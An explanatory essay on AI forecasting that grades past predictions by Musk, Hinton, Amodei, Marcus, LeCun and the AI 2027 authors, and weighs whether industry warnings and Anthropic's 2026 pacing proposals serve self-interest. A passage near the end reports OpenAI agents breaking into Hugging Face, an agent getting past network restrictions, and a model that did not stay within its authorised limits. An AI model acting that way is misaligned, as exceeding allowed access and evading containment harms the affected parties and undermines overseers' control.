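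Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, goes further in her book *Prophecy*. The Irish Times quotes her as writing that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She warns that fear can paralyse people or make them hand power to whoever promises safety, and argues that people produce the future instead of predicting it. Yet she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is a judgement about the size of the risk. Jensen Huang also objects to the effects of predictions when he calls those of armageddon irresponsible, and his objection would apply even to an accurate one.

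The main reply is that a government can't avoid making an estimate, because doing nothing means acting as though the risk were too small to matter. Using words instead of numbers is no safer, because one listener may take "high risk" to mean 10% and another 90%.

Even a low estimate can justify precautions. If *p* is the probability of extinction, *L* the number of people alive and *f* the fraction of the risk that a measure removes, the expected number of lives saved is

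$$p\,f\,L$$

The sceptics in the 2023 debate put the risk at 0.12%. With 8.2 billion people alive, a safety test that removed just 1% of that risk would save about 100,000 lives in expectation, which would justify a fairly expensive test. The argument needs some reason to take the probability seriously, since otherwise anyone could justify any precaution by inventing a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. In this case, even people selected for their doubts gave a non-negligible number after weeks of debate.

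The disagreement matters much more for measures that would themselves do serious harm. Suppose a long worldwide pause would halve the risk but cause 20 million deaths by delaying new medicines. If the risk is 0.12%, as the sceptics estimate, the pause would save about 5 million lives in expectation and do more harm than good. If the risk is 20%, as the worried group estimates, it would save about 820 million. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a strong case against basing such a decision on anyone's p(doom), but a government that rejects the pause is still assuming that the true risk is closer to the sceptics' figure.

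## Predictions that can already be checked

Many predictions about AI have passed their deadlines. Checking one is easy only if it has a defined outcome, a date and a judge whom both sides accept. "A model will score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025" has all three, because software grades the test's programming problems. Software can't decide whether AGI exists, so one question in the 2022 forecasting tournament asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that it does. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

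Sceptics' predictions can also be vague. A critic of fast timelines published a list, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, so that he could later be held to it. It predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of that year. Since METR's report on Anthropic, both sides could claim to be right so far, depending on what "meaningfully" means.

### Musk's deadline of 2025

In April 2024 Elon Musk told the head of Norway's wealth fund that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). The prediction gives a date but no way to test whether AI is "smarter". If the word means beating every person at something, a chess computer did that in 1997. If it means knowing more facts than any one person, chatbots had arguably managed that before Musk spoke.

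But Musk ruled out these easy readings. BusinessLIVE (2024) reports that in the same interview he used "AGI" to mean "smarter than the smartest human", and expected it "probably next year, within two years". By that definition he was wrong about both the end of 2025 and April 2026. In July 2025 the best AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad but missed one of the six problems, while a few teenagers solved them all. The leading model of November 2025 still failed about half of the software tasks that take a professional five hours.

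*2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such claims, calls Musk's prediction "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. It also records his next prediction, made in 2025, that a superintelligence "smarter than any human at anything" would arrive that year or "next year for sure". That prediction runs to the end of 2026 and is much easier to check, because a single task that some person still does better would refute it.

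### Simon, Hinton and Amodei

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". By 1985, no machine was close to this by any definition. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

In his best-known mistake, Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would obviously outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. It also had 55% more radiologists by 2025 than in 2016, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), which adds that Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. One expanding hospital is weak evidence about a whole profession,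 but American hospitals also offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025, as the magazine Works in Progress reported that year.

Hinton's advice assumed that AI would read scans better than people and that hospitals would then need fewer radiologists. The second assumption doesn't follow from the first, because radiologists also carry out procedures and discuss cases with other doctors, and doctors may order more scans if reading them takes less time. Even if AI had matched radiologists at reading images by 2021, hospitals that followed his advice would now be short of staff.

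In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it within a year, without specifying whose code he meant. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), published on an anonymous website, reports that AI generated over 30% of new code at Google and about 20–30% at Microsoft. It also reports that 70–80% at Anthropic was "AI-assisted", which may include code that people largely wrote. Anthropic later announced that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The prediction was clearly wrong for the industry, and wrong by a smaller margin for Amodei's own company.

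The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) also judges that Amodei's prediction was wrong, although it uses a deadline of the end of 2025, three months later than his own.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of the share of work it does. *2025 in AI predictions* rejects line counts as a measure altogether. If AI writes 900 routine lines and a programmer spends two days on the 100 difficult ones, AI has written 90% of the code but done much less than 90% of the work.

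### How AI 2027 is doing

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent that year. They aimed for accuracy and included many numbers that people could check.

Even so, if 2027 passes without superintelligence, that will not necessarily discredit the forecasts of the story's authors. They explained in a later note that 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think it 80% likely to be wrong. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman programmer was 2030.

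In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by comparing the speed of real events with the speed in the story. A grade of 100% means events were on schedule, and 50% means they moved half as fast. For example, the story had the leading AI company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

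Overall, the group put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. A simple average of all 15 predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, and the group didn't want those to dominate the result. The lowest grade, 17%, was for AI's effect on the speed of research. In a reply on Second Thoughts, the group's members said this was mostly because they had changed their estimate of how large the effect had been to begin with.

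Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the overall grade to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). They had dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out known misses. They also admit larger errors. China has not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which happens by mid-2026 in the story, and the survey they used shows no rise in public attention to AI.

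The group's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then METR's November report surprised them. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was by then speeding up progress as much as the story had predicted for five months later. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speedup in November was under 4%.

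On that measure, AI has advanced faster than the story predicted, but on Naam's figures for real research tasks it is far behind. So far, the story seems right about the direction of change and AI's growing role in programming, but it placed most developments somewhat too early.

### Walls that didn't hold

Predictions of limits have often failed as badly. In March 2022 Gary Marcus argued in an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that making neural networks larger would not give them genuine understanding. GPT-4 came out a year later, and scores on almost every test have risen enormously since. Marcus was wrong if he meant that large improvements would stop, but he can still defend the claim if he meant only that size alone would never make the models trustworthy. He gave no date or test, so his prediction is no easier to grade than Musk's remark.

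Yann LeCun made a more specific prediction in a podcast in January 2022. He said that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could explain this by the following year, so his example was wrong, though he may still be right that text is a poor way to learn physical skills.

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor graded a forecast she had made in 2023 about a word puzzle. The puzzle was to write 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. She had guessed that even if AI solved this by 2025, it would still fail some similar puzzle that people find easy. She marked herself wrong, mainly because she had not foreseen reasoning models.

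Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. In the 2022 tournament, participants predicted how well language models would do on three benchmarks (competition mathematics, exam questions and comprehension of long texts) and when AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For Olympiad gold, which came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

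A single outcome can't refute a probability between zero and 100%, but one can still measure how far off it was. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, while somebody who knew nothing and answered 50% would have scored 0.25.

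Forecasts for 2025 erred in the other direction. Survey respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% that year, but it reached 81%. Marcus also did well when his prediction had a short deadline and a definite test. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on a list of ten tasks, and Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that AI could perhaps do one of the ten.

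In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he also doubted that AI would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, and he was largely right. The forecasters who wrote the scenario found that AI was helping a lot with programming but much less with the rest of the research. He also claimed that they had underestimated the time left before general intelligence "by years if not decades", which can't be checked yet.

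| Prediction | Deadline | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965: machines able to do any human work | 1985 | False | No machine came close |
| Hinton, 2016: AI outdoes radiologists, so stop training them | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | False about jobs | Hospitals wanted more radiologists |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | False by his own definition | The smartest people were still better at much intellectual work |
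| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | False | Google and Microsoft were far below 90% |
| *AI 2027*: events up to mid-2026 | Various | Partly right | 70–90% of the predicted pace, by its authors' grading |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Too vague to grade | Progress continued, but he named no test |
| LeCun, 2022: text can't teach a model about the pushed table | None ("never") | False | GPT-4 explained it |
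| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold | 2025 | Much too low | AI reached gold level in July 2025 |
| Marcus, 2025: no system solves more than four of ten tasks | End of 2025 | Correct | AI could perhaps do one |

Predictions judged false can be wrong by very different amounts of time. Simon and Newell were 29 years too early about chess. Aidan McLau, another forecaster in the yearly review, put a 60% chance on an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did that year, but OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved one. If the proof holds up, a government that had prepared for McLau's forecast would have been ready nine months early.

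### Good forecasters and the risk of extinction

Months of argument in the tournament had not settled the dispute between superforecasters and experts, but track records offered another way to do so. If the people who were most accurate about the near future also agreed about the risk of extinction, that would be a reason to trust them.

Once 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on those questions with their estimates of the long-term risks. It found almost no correlation for any of the risks.

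Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than they would have been by assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

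Experts were closer than superforecasters on AI and are also more worried about it, but their forecasts on climate technology are a reason for caution about siding with them. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. Experts may have been closer on AI simply because specialists expect fast change in their own fields, and AI did change fast.

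### Why famous predictions mislead

The table can't show whether enthusiasts or sceptics are better forecasters, because people remember predictions that were spectacularly wrong or surprisingly right. If 1,000 people guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about 31 will get all five right. Someone who hears only about those 31 may think they are skilled forecasters.

Kokotajlo owes part of his reputation to a 2021 blog post that predicted the next five years of AI. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions. For example, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo expected. The post is impressive, and much too detailed for its accuracy to be luck. But Alexander is not an independent judge, because he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. The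 post may also stand out because few people reread the 2021 posts that turned out wrong.

Choosing only failures distorts the record the other way. Marcus recalls promises that driverless cars would be everywhere by 2017 and, in 2023, that chatbots would stop making things up within months. *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 forecasts about 2025, of which nine expected too much of AI and one too little. People who expected an uneventful 2025 had little reason to publish a forecast, and the review warns that those who publish striking short-term predictions tend to expect striking progress.

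A fairer method is to give many people the same questions in advance and count every answer, as the tournament did. Grading each person's original forecast also helps. Otherwise, someone who keeps moving the date can look accurate because their latest date is never far from the event.

### From test scores to jobs and catastrophes

Success at predicting benchmark scores is weak evidence of skill at predicting AI's effects on the world. For example, the respondents who overestimated the SWE-bench score for 2025 underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

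People can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone who expects scores to rise fast may still expect human-level AI to arrive late, because they think benchmarks reveal little about it. It cites this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. Such a person could predict every benchmark score correctly for the next five years, and this still wouldn't show whether their date for human-level AI is accurate.

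Predicting AI's effect on jobs is harder than predicting its performance, because a forecaster also has to know how employers, customers and regulators will respond. Hinton misjudged that response. Forecasters of catastrophes have no past cases to practise on. The tournament will provide a little more evidence in 2030, when its next questions can be scored. One is about the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, so the forecasters who were surprised by AI's performance in mathematics will also be scored on employment.

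## Whether the predictions serve those who make them

Several of the best-known predictions came from heads of AI companies, who have a lot of money at stake. Critics accuse them of exaggerating AI's power to attract investment, inviting rules that favour large firms, and drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. Each charge needs its own evidence, and any of them could be true even if the executives believe their predictions, because people often come to believe what benefits them financially.

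### Attracting investors

The economist Servaas Storm argues in INET's *Russell’s Teapot* that AI chiefs keep investors "enthralled" with unfalsifiable predictions, and that forecasts of mass unemployment frighten workers while advertising the technology's power. He also thinks Silicon Valley's timelines follow its need for funds. The technology critic Paris Marx, too, doubts that the industry can be trusted to describe where AI is heading.

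If Storm is right, predictions should cluster around fundraising, and companies should stress the danger when they address investors. The timing does fit, as Dario Amodei called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The offering closed on 20 November, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). That is about $94 billion, the largest stock-market debut on record. *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports another $26 billion from a private sale.

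But AI companies raise money so often that almost any prediction comes shortly before a funding round. Anthropic had already raised $65 billion in May. To support his claim, Storm would have to show that predicted timelines get shorter when companies need cash, but he simply calls it common knowledge.

Anthropic's share prospectus is better evidence. Of its 335 pages, 93 list risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX's list took 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length is weak evidence of boasting, because companies have to disclose risks to investors, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, says sprawling lists are common. After a close reading, thezvi concludes in *Anthropic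 Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot". That does not fit well with the idea that talk of extinction sells shares. A milder charge of self-interest still stands, because Anthropic also suggested that it was the company best placed to handle the dangers (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026)).

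Investors seem to have paid more attention to ordinary financial news. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that investors cut their estimates of Anthropic's value from as much as $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and again when technology shares fell.

Storm's claim that AI companies need hype because they can't become profitable now looks wrong. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But it still needs investors. By thezvi's count, it has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing, six times the cash it had before the offering.

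### Rules for the largest companies

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, calling Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office". He thinks that rules aimed at laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories write the rules and then keep others out.

A company trying to defend its position would want protection from lawsuits, a national law that overrode stricter state laws, and rules that imposed high fixed costs on every company. A $10 million audit, for example, would have cost Anthropic 0.06% of its revenue for the first half of 2026, but it could ruin a start-up.

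Amodei (2026) asks for none of these. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would bind only companies building the most advanced models, that these companies could still be sued, and that states could require more. Regulators could block a release or even a training run.

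The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic is trying out a shorter wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier. A law limited to those models would mainly slow whichever company was ahead, so a leader that cared only about its lead would have little reason to want one.

Other parts of the plan would help Anthropic. Start-ups would be exempt from the rules while they were small, but would have to meet them as they caught up. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". In his September essay, Amodei proposed that leading companies agree to limit the rate of progress, but admitted that some forms of coordination are "legally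 challenging". Rivals who agree to slow down together can all save money without falling behind one another, whether or not superintelligence is dangerous.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race at the time and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. But the same warning can also lead to a rule that Anthropic would oppose. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. His position protects his business, but someone with no financial stake in Anthropic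 could also hold it.

### Drawing attention away from present harms

In a 2023 article in Scientific American, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna urged people to focus on the real harm AI causes instead of "end-of-humanity hype". *Nature*'s editors made a similar argument that year, in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* criticises. An article in Undark suggests that companies have a motive for the hype, because calling attention to a hypothetical threat costs them far less than dealing with the immediate harms of their products.

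Ball also blames journalists in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He says the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that reporters assume the people who build AI know best. He is right that skill at training models doesn't make someone an expert on how societies respond to them. But Ball doesn't think the company heads are pretending. He writes that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves".

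If predictions of extinction distract ordinary readers from AI's immediate harms, people who have just read such predictions should worry less about biased decisions or disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance and had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times. Some participants read five items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

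Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It didn't make them rate AI as less capable of causing present harms. Every group in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than catastrophes.

One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, with 3,000 people, those who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily be due to chance. That estimate is precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points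 unlikely.

The experiments are good evidence that the predictions don't distract individual readers, at least immediately after they read a few headlines. But participants can rate both dangers highly, while parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space on the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question. Amodei's proposals show how such an effect could arise. The mandatory tests he proposes, as Diario TI lists them, cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, but not discrimination or fake pornography. If lawmakers took that list as their whole agenda, Bender and Hanna's complaint would be justified.

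### Warnings from people with less to gain

The warnings do not appear to be only marketing, since some come from people without an AI product to sell. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he began to warn the public. About 40% of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

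People without a financial stake can still be wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* traces popular fears that technology would destroy civilisation back to the aftermath of the First World War. The mining writer T. A. Rickard was hardly promoting his industry when he warned in 1932 that the misuse of metals had brought humanity to "the very brink of perdition". Critics of AI companies can have a financial stake too. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, have a book to sell and run an institute that depends on donations.

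Some employees have given up equity, or expected to, so that they could speak freely. Jacob Coxon resigned two months before his equity would have vested, and the company then listed at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. Marketing is a poor explanation for either decision. Both are strong evidence that the men meant what they said, though a sincere employee can still misjudge the danger. Similar warnings from colleagues who keep their jobs and shares are weaker evidence of sincerity.

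### Pauses and releases in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after an agent got past network restrictions, it also paused other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The pauses don't show whether the company feared a takeover, because fear of lawsuits could also have led to them.

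In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for slower progress but wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training". Of his three proposed steps, Anthropic immediately committed only to embedded evaluators, and he left coordination among democracies and with China for later. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk agreed with Amodei but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force.

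Anthropic went further on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and related work. Anthropic also began its trial of a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve the next one. This wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. He describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

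Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could be a real sacrifice. It would halve a three-month lead. But outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic lost by waiting. It had expected the last of the computing capacity it rents from SpaceX's AI business to arrive in December, so January may have been a convenient time to start anyway. There is no evidence that this was the reason for the timing, but an embedded evaluator could check.

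Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day despite the delay, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). But Amodei had also written that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude was speeding up the work, and shares in Salesforce and Adobe fell. Investors may have been responding to that news, so the rise doesn't show that they reward caution.

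Meanwhile, AI companies kept competing. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, which is the process Amodei wants to slow. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds that the company sometimes makes sacrifices for safety and sometimes doesn't.

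| Fact | What it fits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon left before his equity vested | Sincerity | It cost him money |
| Amodei's law would keep lawsuits and stricter state rules | Mostly sincerity | Both expose Anthropic to costs |
| Anthropic played down extinction in its prospectus | Self-interest | The danger might put investors off |
| Anthropic's founders hold shares worth about $150 billion | Self-interest | They profit if the company keeps growing |
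| OpenAI paused training and shelved a model | Both | It had safety, legal and reputational reasons |
| Anthropic postponed its next model | Both | The delay may be costly, but a safer model is also a better product |
| Six companies signed a voluntary accord | Both | Signing costs little, whatever the signatory believes |
| The companies kept racing | Both | They want to win, or fear that a less careful rival will |

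Sincerity is particularly hard to test in the last row. Amodei argues that a careful company at the front of the field can lead its rivals to adopt better practices. He may well believe this, but the argument would justify almost any speed that kept Anthropic competitive.

### What a motive can show

Probability theory gives a way to discount a warning from someone with a motive. Let *D* mean that the danger is real and *W* that a particular person warns about it. Then

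$$\frac{P(D\mid W)}{P(\text{not }D\mid W)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(W\mid D)}{P(W\mid \text{not }D)}$$

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. A disinterested expert would warn of it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, so the expert's warning raises the listener's estimate to 31%. A company head who profits from warnings would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 80% of the time if it weren't, so that warning alone raises the estimate from 10% to only 11%.

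The motive makes the warning almost worthless as evidence, which is a good reason to check the claim. But it is no reason to consider the claim false, so it doesn't lower the listener's estimate below 10%. Only evidence about AI itself, such as how agents behave in tests, could do that.

People who deny the danger have motives too. Jensen Huang was running Nvidia, which sells the chips for AI training, when he called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Le Pogam's start-up would benefit from light regulation, and Donald Trump, who rejected a slowdown, wants the United States to win the AI race. Neither these motives nor Amodei's shares show whether AI is dangerous.

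Yann LeCun has left Meta to found a company that builds world models, so he gains if investors lose faith in language models. His prediction about the pushed table was wrong and his doubts about physical skill are plausible, regardless of his financial interest.
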